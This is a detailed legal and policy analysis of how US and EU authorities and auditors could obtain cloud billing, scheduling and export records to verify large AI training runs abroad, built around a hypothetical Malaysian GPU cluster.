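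Microsoft lost before two judges in New York, and the court held it in contempt. In 2016 an appeals court reversed those rulings, holding that Congress had not meant the Act's warrants to apply to content stored abroad. The government appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court. Less than a month after the Court heard arguments, Congress changed the law, and the government obtained a new warrant under the changed law. The Court then dismissed the case as moot in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018).

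The CLOUD Act added a section to the U.S. Code that requires a provider to preserve or disclose records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. The section does not lower the showing investigators must make, so they need the same subpoena, order or warrant for a Malaysian customer's records as for a Texan customer's. It applies only to companies under the jurisdiction of American courts.

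The Microsoft dispute over e-mails stored in Dublin offers limited guidance on billing records. Microsoft never contested the demand for customer records, because they were already in the United States, and nobody doubted that it could retrieve the e-mails. The Supreme Court did not have to decide what "control" means. The CLOUD Act does not define the word either, so courts have to rely on older cases about producing documents in lawsuits.

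Many courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the documents on demand, but the federal appeals court in New York has accepted a looser test, under which the practical ability to get them can be enough. The difference could matter to a verifier because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have their headquarters in western states where the federal appeals court uses the legal-right test. A prosecutor investigating a crime in New York, however, could apply to a court there.

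The US provider in the Malaysian example might run its data centers through a wholly owned local company. The provider would still possess any billing data already in its group-wide systems. The scheduling logs may exist only in Malaysia, but a parent can normally instruct a wholly owned subsidiary to hand over its files, so a court would probably find that the provider controls them under either test.

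AWS's European Sovereign Cloud is a harder version of this case. AWS owns the cloud's German companies, which suggests control, but only staff in the EU can enter the systems. Under the practical test, AWS could argue that nobody in Seattle can fetch the logs. Ownership would count for more under the legal-right test, since a parent that designed the barrier could presumably also tell its subsidiary to produce the records. No court seems to have ruled on a cloud designed this way.

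In a joint venture where the provider and a Malaysian partner each owned half of the operating company, whether the provider controls the records would depend on their contracts. A shareholder often has a right to see the accounts and appoint directors, but may not have a right to see logs of what each customer rented. The support contract could be more useful than the shareholders' agreement, because if the provider's engineers receive system logs to fix faults, the provider possesses those copies regardless of who owns the venture. A verifier should therefore demand both contracts before arguing about control.

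When an independent local operator runs a cloud service, the provider's name on the service matters little in deciding whether an American court can make the provider produce the operator's records. In 1999, in *In re Citric Acid Litigation*, the appeals court for the western states declined to make the American accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand produce documents held by its Swiss namesake. The firms shared a brand and an international network, but the American firm had no legal right to the Swiss firm's papers. Microsoft's position with 21Vianet in China looks similar, so an American court probably could not make Microsoft produce 21Vianet's customer logs.

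At Stargate UAE, investigators could demand whatever Oracle holds without cooperation from Abu Dhabi. Records that only G42 holds would be harder to get. If G42 becomes a US company, American courts should have much clearer jurisdiction over it, and the dispute would then be about whether the new American company controls its affiliates' files in the UAE.

### Export officials, industrial surveys and Congress

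BIS can ask for records without a criminal case. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it inspect the books of anyone subject to the export rules and issue subpoenas, which a federal court can enforce. BIS can ask an exporter for the files it must keep on a shipment of accelerators. Those files may show how many chips went to a foreign data center, even if the cloud provider refuses to disclose its customer logs.

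The Stored Communications Act complicates a demand for the logs themselves. It has no general exception for regulatory inspections, so a provider could refuse an informal request for customer records and insist on a subpoena. A subpoena would entitle BIS only to the Act's short list of records. Those records could help show whether the November rule covers the customer, but the list does not clearly include the amount of computing power used.

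In 2024 CDT, an American civil-liberties group, raised a related objection to a proposed rule that would have required cloud companies to report certain foreign customers who trained large models. CDT argued in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that the Stored Communications Act prohibits providers from disclosing a customer's contact and payment details without a subpoena or other legal process. CDT was an advocate, and no court ruled on the point, but the statute's text supports its argument. BIS could avoid the problem by making the customer's written consent to disclosure a condition of a license, because the Act allows disclosure with consent.

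BIS has less legal power abroad. It can ask a foreign data center for records, but it can't easily get a court there to enforce the request. Its main leverage is the supply of chips, because it can refuse licenses and restrict future sales to a company that won't answer. The November rule's presumption against exporters adds similar pressure. Neither would work well on an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

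Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gives the government a broader power. It lets the president require information from companies when it is needed to administer the Act, which concerns the industrial capacity behind national defense. The Commerce Department has used this power to survey whole industries. In such a survey, the department could ask each US cloud company how many accelerators it runs in Malaysia and what share its largest customer used in each month of the year. Companies might accept these questions more readily than a demand for named accounts, because totals reveal less about any one customer and conflict less with the Stored Communications Act.

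A survey produces the company's own answers, though, and the government would have to ask separately for the logs behind them. The law usually bars publication of business information that companies submit in confidence, so a verifier outside the government might never see the results. Refusing to answer carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, which is modest for a company of this size. Section 705, like most of the Act, lapses unless Congress renews it. It was due to expire at the end of September 2025, so anyone relying on it has to check that it was in force on the date of the demand.

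Committees of Congress can issue subpoenas too. The Stored Communications Act defines a governmental entity as a department or agency, and committees have argued that this does not include Congress. If they are right, a provider could give a committee billing lines and telemetry without the court order that a prosecutor would need. The House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021 demanded customers' call records from telephone companies, and some customers sued to stop it. The committees' argument is plausible, but a cautious provider might still want a court's ruling before complying.

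A committee needs a legislative purpose, such as deciding whether to write a law on foreign training runs, and can't use a subpoena just to prosecute a company. Enforcement is slow. If a company refuses to comply, the committee can ask its chamber to hold the company in contempt, but a criminal prosecution then depends on the Justice Department, and a civil lawsuit can take years. A House subpoena also lapses when that Congress ends, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A verifier who got a House committee's help in December 2026 would have only a few weeks before a new committee had to start again.

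### What European authorities can demand

Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence* (2026), an article by a US law firm, says that since 18 August 2026 authorities in one EU country have been able to send a binding order directly to a cloud company's representative in another. This is faster than the requests between governments that they largely relied on before. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative if it offers covered services there, and both the company and its representative can be liable for noncompliance. All member states except Denmark take part.

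The new e-Evidence Regulation applies wherever the provider stores the data. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*, a provider normally has 10 days to hand over the data, or 8 hours in an emergency. Authorities can also order the provider to preserve data for 60 days, with a 30-day extension and more time once they have formally requested the data. Fines can reach 2% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, which for a hyperscaler would be billions of dollars.

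The European Union limits these orders to criminal proceedings and the enforcement of certain prison sentences. A suspected sanctions offense or fraud could qualify, but a regulator could not use them to check whether a model's training exceeded 10^25 FLOP, because the AI Act punishes breaches with administrative fines.

The regulation sorts data differently from American law. "Subscriber data" includes the customer's identity, billing and payment details, and the type and duration of the service. A public prosecutor can order it. "Traffic data" is information that a provider's systems generate about the use of a service, such as the date, time, duration and size of an interaction, and an order for it generally needs a judge's approval. Hourly records of rented machines could be either, since they are used for billing but also describe use. Telemetry, if it comes under the regulation at all,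 looks more like traffic data. Orders for traffic data are normally limited to offenses with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The authorities in the representative's country may also be able to refuse the order if the conduct is not a crime there, which could cause trouble if one member state criminalized secret training runs before the others.

Two conditions on the provider's service could matter at a site like the one in Malaysia. A service that processes data for its users qualifies only if storing data is a "defining component" of it. An ordinary cloud service, where customers keep training data and saved copies of the model, should meet this test. A company that rents out only bare accelerators could argue that storage is incidental. The order must also concern a service offered in the EU. This would be easy to show if a French company rented the Malaysian cluster. If the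 customer were in Singapore, the provider could say that the service it sold had no connection with Europe, even though it sells the same machines to customers in Paris. The regulation has applied for only a few months, so courts have had little time to settle either point.

If a host country's law forbids the provider to hand over records, an American court can weigh the two countries' interests. For such conflicts, the European Union (2023) created a review procedure in which an EU court decides whether to uphold or lift the order for the records.

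Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States under the CLOUD Act that let their authorities send orders directly to American providers when investigating serious crime, although the orders can't target people in the United States. Like the e-Evidence Regulation, the agreements don't help with a regulatory inquiry where no crime is suspected.

### What an AI regulator can ask for

The AI Act lets the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, demand information even when no crime is suspected. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin using this power in August 2026. It can require the company responsible for a general-purpose model to supply the model's technical documentation and any other information needed to judge whether the company is following the rules. For the largest models, the documentation must include the training time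 and the compute used. The Commission can fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act calls that company a "provider", meaning the business that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The term does not include a company that only rents out the accelerators. The Commission could use this power to ask Google for the allocation logs behind Gemini, because Google is the developer, but not to demand that Google Cloud disclose another developer's usage. The power would not cover a developer that trains a model in Malaysia and never offers it in the EU.

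The Commission can still get cloud records through the developer. It could request the invoices and the detailed usage report that cloud customers can export, but it would be relying on the developer to supply the full version. It would be better to ask the developer to authorize its cloud company to send the records directly. American law allows this with the customer's consent, and the developer could not edit the records on the way. It is less clear whether the Commission could punish a developer for refusing consent, because its power is to demand information, which is different from demanding a signed release. A refusal would at least give the Commission a reason to examine the declared figure more closely.

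A verifier with no legal powers could use the same method. A developer that wanted others to believe its account of a training run could tell its cloud company to give an auditor the billing and scheduling records for that period. A developer with something to hide would refuse, and the auditor could not compel it to share the records.

### Powers by requester

Each entry covers a demand to an outside cloud provider, except the one for the AI Office, which has to ask the developer.

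| Requester | Power | Trigger | Records reached | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agency or grand jury | Subpoena | An inquiry within its authority | Customer's identity, dates and types of service, means of payment | Number of accelerators is not clearly included |
| US prosecutor | Court order | Specific facts relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation | Billing lines, scheduling records and probably telemetry | Needs a suspected crime |
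| US prosecutor | Warrant | Probable cause | All of the above, and content | Needs a suspected crime and stronger evidence |
| Any US government body | Preservation request | None | Freezes existing records for up to 180 days | Does not hand anything over |
| BIS | Inspection or subpoena | Export-control inquiry | Export files, and the short subpoena list for cloud customers | Stored Communications Act may block usage records |
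| US Commerce Department | Defense Production Act survey | National defense purpose | Company's answers, including totals by country | Self-reported, often confidential, and the power can lapse |
| Congressional committee | Subpoena | Legislative purpose | Possibly all records except content | Slow to enforce, and House subpoenas lapse with each Congress |
| EU prosecutor | e-Evidence order | Criminal proceedings | Identity, billing details, type and duration of service | Detailed usage may need a judge |
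| EU judge | e-Evidence order | Criminal proceedings, normally for a more serious offense | Usage data, and perhaps telemetry | Services that only rent accelerators may fall outside it |
| EU AI Office | Request for information | A general-purpose model on the EU market | Developer's documentation, invoices and usage reports | Cannot compel the cloud company |
| Private auditor or treaty body | Agreement | Developer's or provider's willingness | Whatever the agreement covers | No power to compel anyone |

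## Standing duties to keep and report records on large customers

Most of the powers in the table help only officials who already have a company or site in mind. An official who has never heard of the Malaysian cluster will not send a subpoena about it. A standing duty removes that obstacle by requiring companies to record or report every instance of an event named in the law, such as a large rental or a shipment of chips.

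As of December 2026, no American rule appears to require a cloud provider to report a large training run abroad. The Commerce Department proposed such a duty in January 2024 but does not seem to have put it into force. The narrower remote-access rule of November 2026 requires chip suppliers and data center operators to find out whether companies from China and other listed countries are using a foreign site, and the resulting files may help a verifier.

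### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

The 2024 proposal carried out parts of two executive orders. One, from January 2021, required the department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to disguise their attacks. The other, Executive Order 14110, added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The proposal covered US companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning basic computing resources, such as rented accelerators, on which customers run their own software.

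Each provider would have had to identify its foreign customers and the people who ultimately owned their accounts. It would have had to record each customer's name, address, e-mail address, telephone number, means of payment and the IP addresses used to access the account, and keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

A provider would have had a separate duty to report training. It would have had to file a report, normally within 15 days, once it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. Knowledge would have included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by ignoring obvious signs. The duty would also have applied if a customer rented accelerators for another purpose and later switched to training.

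The report would have named the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of accelerator, and the developer's measures for protecting the finished model from theft. These details would have been nearly ideal for a verifier. But the provider can't see inside the workload, so it would have had to get much of this information from the customer, and the estimated number of operations might have been the developer's own figure.

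Commerce left the definition of a reportable model for later, and until then the executive order's default applied. Under that default, the training run had to use more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data center, with a fast internal network and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so the Malaysian cluster would peak at about 1.6 × 10^19, less than a fifth of the required speed.

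Even the 60,000 H100s that Heim and colleagues estimated for a 10^26 run would reach only 6 × 10^19 in that format. In the 8-bit format, the same chips are twice as fast and would exceed the threshold. A run of the size that worried the government might have been reportable or not depending on which format was used to calculate peak speed. A developer could also have stayed below the default threshold by dividing the cluster between two data centers.

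A US provider would also have had to make its foreign resellers identify their own customers and tell it about any reportable training. The provider would then have had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If the reseller was honest, this would have dealt with the problem of accounts that carry only the reseller's name.

The proposal would have revealed a large training run in Malaysia by a Singaporean developer renting from an American company, but not the same run by a Californian developer, because the duty applied only to foreign customers. The Singaporean developer could also have avoided being reported by renting from a non-American provider.

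### Privacy and constitutional objections

CDT objected that the Stored Communications Act bars providers from giving the government customers' details without legal process. This applies more to the proposed training reports, which would have sent customers' names and payment details to the Commerce Department without a subpoena, than to the identity records, which providers would have kept without disclosing. An agency cannot normally override a statute by regulation, so Commerce would have needed a persuasive answer to the objection, another statute that gave it the power to require the reports, or the customer's consent. Providers could have written consent into their contracts, but some foreign customers would have refused to sign.

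IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said the bill would give American companies "legal clarity", which suggests that its sponsors saw the present law as an obstacle. A voluntary system would probably produce reports about suspicious customers but not about a well-known developer training lawfully abroad.

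The Constitution probably allows a reporting duty if Congress drafts it carefully. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep customer records and report large cash transactions. In 2015 it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot, because hotels could be penalized for refusing before they had a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker. The Court left in place the hotels' duty to keep the registers. A rule that made cloud companies keep records and report rentals above a fixed size looks more like the banking law. It would resemble the ordinance if it also let officials browse customer accounts whenever they liked.

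Lu warns that a provider might become an agent of the government. This concern is more serious for a standing duty than for a single request, because the government would be ordering the search in advance for every customer. Requiring a report compiled from billing data would avoid most of this problem, unlike requiring providers to look inside customers' workloads for signs of training.

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 left the training reports without a supporting order. The revocation did not cover the 2021 order, so customer identification still has a basis, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule on either. Sponsors in Congress were still asking for permission to report in June 2026, which also suggests that no final rule exists.

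### What section 744.24 covers

The November rule attaches duties to the chips instead of to American cloud companies. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), follows an executive order in using "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". Section 744.24 of the export regulations, its main provision on data centers, sets the limit of 12 million TPP. The listed countries are Macau and 22 others under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

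The limit applies to "aggregate TPP", the total for all the chips the customer can access. A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations times the number of bits in each number. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 system, with 72 chips each, are enough to exceed the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government announced in January 2025 and never enforced, would have let a customer receive more than twice as much in a year without a license. Twelve million TPP is a tiny fraction of what a leading developer uses for its largest training runs.

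*New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that chips in "linked data centers" count together. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. If a Chinese company rented 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand, the total would be over the limit if the operator ran both sites as one pool, but each site would stay under it if they were unconnected. The firm says the rule leaves unclear whether an operator must also add together the capacity it gives to separate Chinese customers, which could matter a great deal to a provider with dozens of small ones.

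Most cloud regions have some network connection to each other, and the rule covers digital links as well as physical ones. It is harder to determine whether the sites work "as a unified whole". An operator that wants to show they don't will need network diagrams and scheduling policies, which a verifier could also use to judge whether a training run could have spanned both sites.

The rule can also apply long after the chips arrive. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even if the machines stay in the same racks under the same operator. If the provider in the Malaysian example rented the cluster to a French company this year and a Chinese company next year, the second rental could need a license. The date of the change would be in the provider's scheduling records.

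According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the restriction also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or supplies models to it. An operator therefore has to learn something about its customers' business that it can't learn from account names and accelerator-hours. The law firm expects operators to need new contract terms to get this information.

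BIS also relies on the older requirement for sites where a listed-country company uses more than half of the compute. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS maintains that this requirement has always followed from section 744.23, which covers exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in such a country. The two tests can give different results. A Chinese tenant using 5,000 of a site's 16,384 H100s would be far over the 12 million TPP limit but well under half of the compute. A tenant using 600 of 1,000 H100s would be over half of the compute but, at 9.5 million TPP, under the limit.

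A verifier therefore needs both the customer's allocation and the total capacity at each site. Billing records normally show the allocation, but they may not show total capacity, because idle machines and the operator's own machines generate no customer bills.

Commercial recommender systems, which rank products or content for users, are exempt, but the company relying on the exemption must file a report with BIS. Officials would learn from the filing that a large group of accelerators at a foreign site serves a Chinese company. The filing would also put the company on record as using them only for ranking and suggesting, as the exemption requires. If telemetry later showed thousands of those accelerators working in step for weeks, the company would have to explain it.

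### Customer checks and the files they create

To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, an exporter has to get information about the foreign data center's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. BIS expects the exporter to keep these records, according to National Law Review's other summary of the rule. The exporter must also tell the recipient that a later change to a prohibited use will need a license. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the notice must explain that the party using or transferring the hardware for that purpose has to obtain the license.

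These requirements should produce a dated file for each large shipment. It might contain the operator's screening policy, a list of its main customers and their owners, and a letter warning the operator about changes of use. A verifier could compare the customer list with the provider's billing records. If a company accounts for a third of the accelerator-hours at the site but is missing from the list, either the screening failed or the company became a customer later.

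The rule covers who the customers are and how much capacity they can reach, but it does not require the operator to measure anything by the hour. An operator could therefore satisfy an exporter with ownership charts and signed assurances. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer nonetheless thinks that companies will have to find a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. Operators that do will create the allocation records a verifier wants, though they may keep them only as monthly totals.

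Some of the files will record a company's assessment of itself. A hyperscaler that buys accelerators in the United States and ships them to its own cloud region in Malaysia may be both the exporter and the operator. WilmerHale points out that the rule makes no exception for data centers that American companies run. But the exporter is supposed to check the operator from outside, and if both are the same company, one department is only questioning another, so the file deserves less weight.

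The Stored Communications Act treats the two arrangements differently. If an outside supplier exports the chips, the Act lets a cloud company give it customer information, because the supplier is not a government body. BIS could then ask the supplier for that information. If the cloud company is the exporter, the Act may bind it, and BIS would probably need legal process or the customer's consent to get the same customer list. A court might object to the first route if the government was clearly using the supplier to avoid the Act.

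A January 2026 Federal Register notice contains an earlier version of the same idea. It allowed certain chip exports to China on the condition, among others, that the final recipient screen its customers to prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. A verifier may therefore find screening records at a site in China too, although a Chinese operator would hold them.

Export regulations have generally required companies to keep records of a transaction for five years after the export or the end of the transaction, whichever is later. The records include contracts, invoices, correspondence and accounts. The November rule amends the record-keeping part of the regulations, so anyone relying on the five-year period should check the current wording.

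If the 16,384 accelerators left for Malaysia in January 2027, the shipping file should be kept until at least January 2032, but the usage logs may not be. The retention duty covers export transactions, and selling 90 days of computing to a French company would not normally count as one. However, BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer, so the contract and access records that document the change could count as export records too. The operator would then have to keep them for as long as the shipping papers.

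### The February 2027 deadline

Section 744.24 has a separate provision for data centers that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from listed countries when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that filing an application by that date is not enough. BIS did not define "significant", but WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million limit.

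License applications could be the best new evidence about existing foreign clusters, because an operator would have to tell BIS where the site is, who the customer is and how much hardware the customer uses. But an operator has reasons not to apply. If a Chinese company used more than half of the operator's site in 2025, the original export may have been illegal under BIS's reading of the older provision, and an application would document the possible violation.

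BIS says companies that broke the older requirement should disclose it voluntarily. A disclosure might be very informative, since a company seeking leniency has to explain what happened and provide supporting documents. But Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable", and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* suggests that many companies in China and Southeast Asia will be surprised to learn that BIS thinks the ban dates from 2023. An operator with a good legal argument may prefer to keep quiet and end the contract.

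That choice would also leave a trace. If a customer's machines at a Malaysian site all stopped in the second week of February 2027, the scheduling records would show the date, and a verifier could ask what the machines had been doing until then. If an operator instead moved the same work to another company's account, the billing records would show one customer leaving and another of almost the same size arriving, perhaps on the same machines.

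Outsiders are unlikely to see the license applications, because the 2018 export-control statute generally makes the information in them confidential unless the government decides that releasing it is in the national interest. A private auditor or a treaty body would have to ask the operator for its copy.

### Monthly reports on chip shipments

The license requirement for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia also covers Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers all five countries at high risk of diversion, meaning the rerouting of chips to prohibited users. Under section 743.10, exporters must report monthly to BIS on shipments that are exempt because the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

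According to National Law Review, the report must name the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users. It must also give the export classification, product name and number, TPP, quantity and transaction date. The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so a report on a mid-December 2026 shipment should reach BIS on 4 January 2027.

If the American provider in the example built its cluster with new chips, the reports should total 16,384 H100s, or 2,048 if the exporter counts complete servers. The dates would show the earliest point at which a run could have used the whole cluster. If an independent server maker supplied the chips, its figures would also help check the number of accelerators the provider says it has in Malaysia.

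The reports do not cover chips that arrived before the rule took effect, or shipments to countries outside the five. They also stop when the hardware is delivered, so a monthly report would look the same whether the provider trained a model on the chips, rented them to a bank or left them in a warehouse.

When the recipient in one of the five countries is not American, the exporter needs a license, and BIS gets its information from the application instead of a monthly report. BIS should therefore have a document about every lawful new shipment of advanced chips to Malaysia. Neither the applications nor the reports will cover smuggled chips, and the operator's own records may be the first sign of them.

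### A US developer training abroad

Suppose a developer based in California rents the Malaysian cluster's 16,384 accelerators for 90 days and uses all of them for one run. The developer is not from a listed country, so section 744.24 does not require a license as long as the developer isn't working for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. The exporter reports the chips when they arrive. Nobody has to tell BIS that the run has begun, how long it lasted or how many operations it used.

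A provider would need a license to rent the same cluster to a Chinese customer even for a single afternoon, because the limit doesn't depend on the length of the rental. To calculate training compute, a verifier would still need the accelerator-hours and an estimate of how heavily the chips were used.

The rule may deliberately exclude American customers, given its stated purpose. But it covers the wrong set of customers for a verifier interested in all large runs abroad. It provides little information about a company such as OpenAI beyond the exporters' files on the hardware and its users, even at a site as large as Stargate UAE is supposed to become.

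The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a report of the training run itself. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model's training passes 10^25 FLOP, or once the developer knows that it will, and must include information showing that the model met the threshold. This applies wherever the model was trained, so the Californian developer would have to report its run in Malaysia if it planned to offer the model in the EU. However, the notice comes from the developer and need not identify the data center, and a developer that kept the model for internal use might not have to file one.

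| Duty | Who files or keeps it | What sets it off | What it could show about the Malaysian cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal (apparently never final) | US cloud provider, with help from foreign resellers | A foreign customer's very large training run | Customer, estimated operations, dates |
| Exporter's customer checks, section 744.24 | Exporter, with information from the operator | Shipment of advanced chips to a foreign data center | Operator's screening and possibly its main customers |
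| License for existing data centers | Operator | Significant computing power supplied to listed-country companies before the rule | Customer and amount of hardware |
| Monthly report, section 743.10 | Exporter | Exempt shipment to one of five countries | Number and type of chips, recipient, date of the transaction |
| EU notification | Developer | Model above 10^25 FLOP intended for the EU market | That a run passed the threshold |

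### Customers who move to other providers

A reporting duty gives customers a reason to leave the companies it covers. The 2024 proposal applied only to American providers, so a foreign developer could have rented the same Nvidia chips from a local company. The American provider would have lost the business without the government learning anything.

The November rule handles this better. It covers Malaysian-owned data centers with American chips as well as American-owned ones. BIS also kept a separate rule that extends its authority to many advanced chips made abroad with American technology. A Chinese customer would have to find an operator with chips outside American control, or one willing to break the law. Both kinds exist, but they may not be able to offer thousands of the newest accelerators on one fast network.

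*BIS Buys a New Toaster* identifies a more surprising alternative, renting computing power in the United States. Section 744.24 applies to foreign data centers, so by its terms it does not cover American ones. A Chinese developer could therefore replace its Malaysian cluster with one in Virginia without triggering the section, though other laws might still apply. For a verifier, the move would at least bring the machines, the staff and probably all the records within reach of an American court.

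### Whether the remote-access rule will survive

The 2018 statute gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. That list does not obviously cover renting out computing time, and BIS used to say it didn't. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority from Congress.

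The government's best answer is probably that the rule still regulates chips. A license can restrict what the buyer does with an exported item, and BIS has long controlled exports based on end use. On this view, asking whether a data center will serve a Chinese company is no different from asking whether a machine tool will end up in a missile factory. This argument is fairly strong when the exporter knows of the Chinese customer before shipping.

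The argument is weaker when the chips have been in Malaysia for two years and the operator only signs a new customer. Nobody has moved the hardware or handed it to anyone, so calling the change a "transfer" stretches the word. Since 2024, federal courts have had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. But the 2018 statute exempts BIS from the usual procedure for challenging agency rules in court, so a court might first consider the question when a company defends itself against a penalty.

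A successful challenge could leave much of the evidence in place. The monthly reports and the licenses for the five countries concern physical shipments, which BIS clearly has authority to control. Exporters would still have the customer files they had already collected, at least until the retention period ended. The provision most at risk is the one through which a verifier would learn of a change of customer at an existing site.

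The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by extending export controls to remote use of controlled items. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but according to WilmerHale the bill had not become law by 18 November 2026. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. It would mainly strengthen the legal basis for controls like section 744.24. Making anyone report how much compute a training run used would still require a further rule.

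BIS may change its rule before then. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects. A verifier should note which version was in force on the date of a rental.

### Regular audits of the compute that providers supply

Auditing providers at fixed intervals, sometimes called compute provisioning audits, could cover both American and foreign customers. The provider would list how many accelerators it supplied to each large customer, where and for how long, and an outside auditor would check the list against the underlying records. The auditor could use billing and scheduling data without inspecting anyone's code.

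The list would have to include the provider's own AI teams and any affiliates, because an audit of large users would otherwise miss a company that trained a model on its own accelerators. The list should also name foreign subsidiaries and partner-run sites, even if the entry for a site run by 21Vianet is only a statement that the American company does not hold the records.

The audit interval matters because a run can span two audit periods. Suppose the auditor flags any customer that uses more than 20 million accelerator-hours in a calendar quarter. If the 90-day reservation in Malaysia began in the middle of November, about 17.7 million of its 35,389,440 accelerator-hours would fall in each of two quarters, and the auditor would not flag the customer. The auditor could catch this by using a running 12-month total instead.

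But a 12-month total has the opposite problem, because a business that kept 2,300 accelerators busy all year on customer service would also pass 20 million hours. The provider should therefore also report the largest number of accelerators each customer held at once. The combination of 16,384 accelerators and 35 million hours in 90 days suggests a large training run much more strongly than either figure alone.

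Audits could also reduce the conflict with the Stored Communications Act. If the provider agreed, a private auditor could check the records and report totals to the government without customers' names. Officials would learn, for example, that one unnamed customer had used 35 million accelerator-hours in Malaysia. They would still need a subpoena to learn the name, and the report alone would not show that anyone had committed a crime. A legislature that wanted names in the report would have to change the Act or make customer consent a condition of large rentals.

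The auditor's independence would be a weak point if the provider chose and paid it, as companies do with financial auditors. A regulator could assign auditors instead, but that would make the program larger and more intrusive. Auditors could also miss a training run split between providers unless they were allowed to compare the providers' customer lists, which providers would resist because the lists reveal their most valuable customers.

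## Testing whether the records are complete and unaltered

An auditor or investigator who obtains the Malaysian records needs two separate tests to decide how far to trust them. Records are complete if they cover every hour that the accelerators worked. They have integrity if nobody has changed the entries since the system made them. A provider could hand over an unaltered billing log that leaves out its own researchers' usage, or a complete one in which somebody has changed 2,048 machines to 248.

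To check that a record is unaltered, a verifier compares it with an earlier copy or fingerprint of it. To check that the records are complete, the verifier needs a record from another source, such as a power meter.

### Hours billed and hours used

A billing system records what a customer owes, which can be more or less than what the customer used. Bills overstate use when the customer pays for idle machines, as under a fixed reservation. Renting on demand brings the two closer because, according to Heim and colleagues, providers bill such machines in units ranging from seconds to hours. Even then, the customer pays whether or not the accelerators are calculating. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s. After an interruption, thousands of machines may wait while the job restarts from its last saved copy,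 and a customer renting them would keep paying.

Bills that understate use are a bigger problem for a verifier because they can hide a run. Credits are the simplest case. Providers give them to start-ups and to customers they want to attract, and a customer with enough credits may owe nothing. AWS's usage report lists a credit as a separate line with a negative amount, so the hours stay on the report even if the total due is zero. A verifier has to add up usage quantities, not dollars, to find those hours. It is safest to ask any provider for its usage lines before credits and discounts.

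A provider can also invest in a developer by supplying computing instead of cash. Semafor reported in November 2023 that a significant part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI took this form. If an investor pays cash and the developer spends it on the investor's cloud, there should be ordinary invoices. If the investor promises a quantity of computing, the hours may be listed at a price of zero, or appear only in a statement of how much computing is still owed. The verifier then needs the investment agreement and those statements. These records may be fairly reliable, because the developer gave up something valuable for the hours, often shares.

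Some usage involves no customer, because providers run their own models and test new machines under heavy load for hours or days to find faulty parts. A provider that wanted to hide a training run could label it as maintenance, but weeks of testing on 16,384 accelerators at once would be hard to explain.

Auditors who start from the bill and look for the machines behind it can find charges for work that never happened, but to find work that nobody billed, they have to start from the machines. Suppose a verifier randomly picks 300 machine-hours in which power readings show a machine was busy, and looks for each one in the billing and allocation records. If 1% of busy machine-hours are missing from the records, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

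### How long the records last

The records that show what the hardware was doing disappear first. CloudWatch, the AWS service that shows customers measurements of their machines, keeps measurements taken less than a minute apart for 3 hours, one-minute measurements for 15 days, five-minute ones for 63 days and hourly ones for 455 days, according to AWS's *GetMetricStatistics*. AWS merges older measurements into coarser ones. An hourly figure still has a minimum and a maximum, which would show that a machine's load dropped sharply during the hour but not when.

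CloudWatch normally records a rented machine's processor, disk and network activity. It records accelerator activity only if the customer installs software to send it, so a verifier may find no accelerator data even for the previous day.

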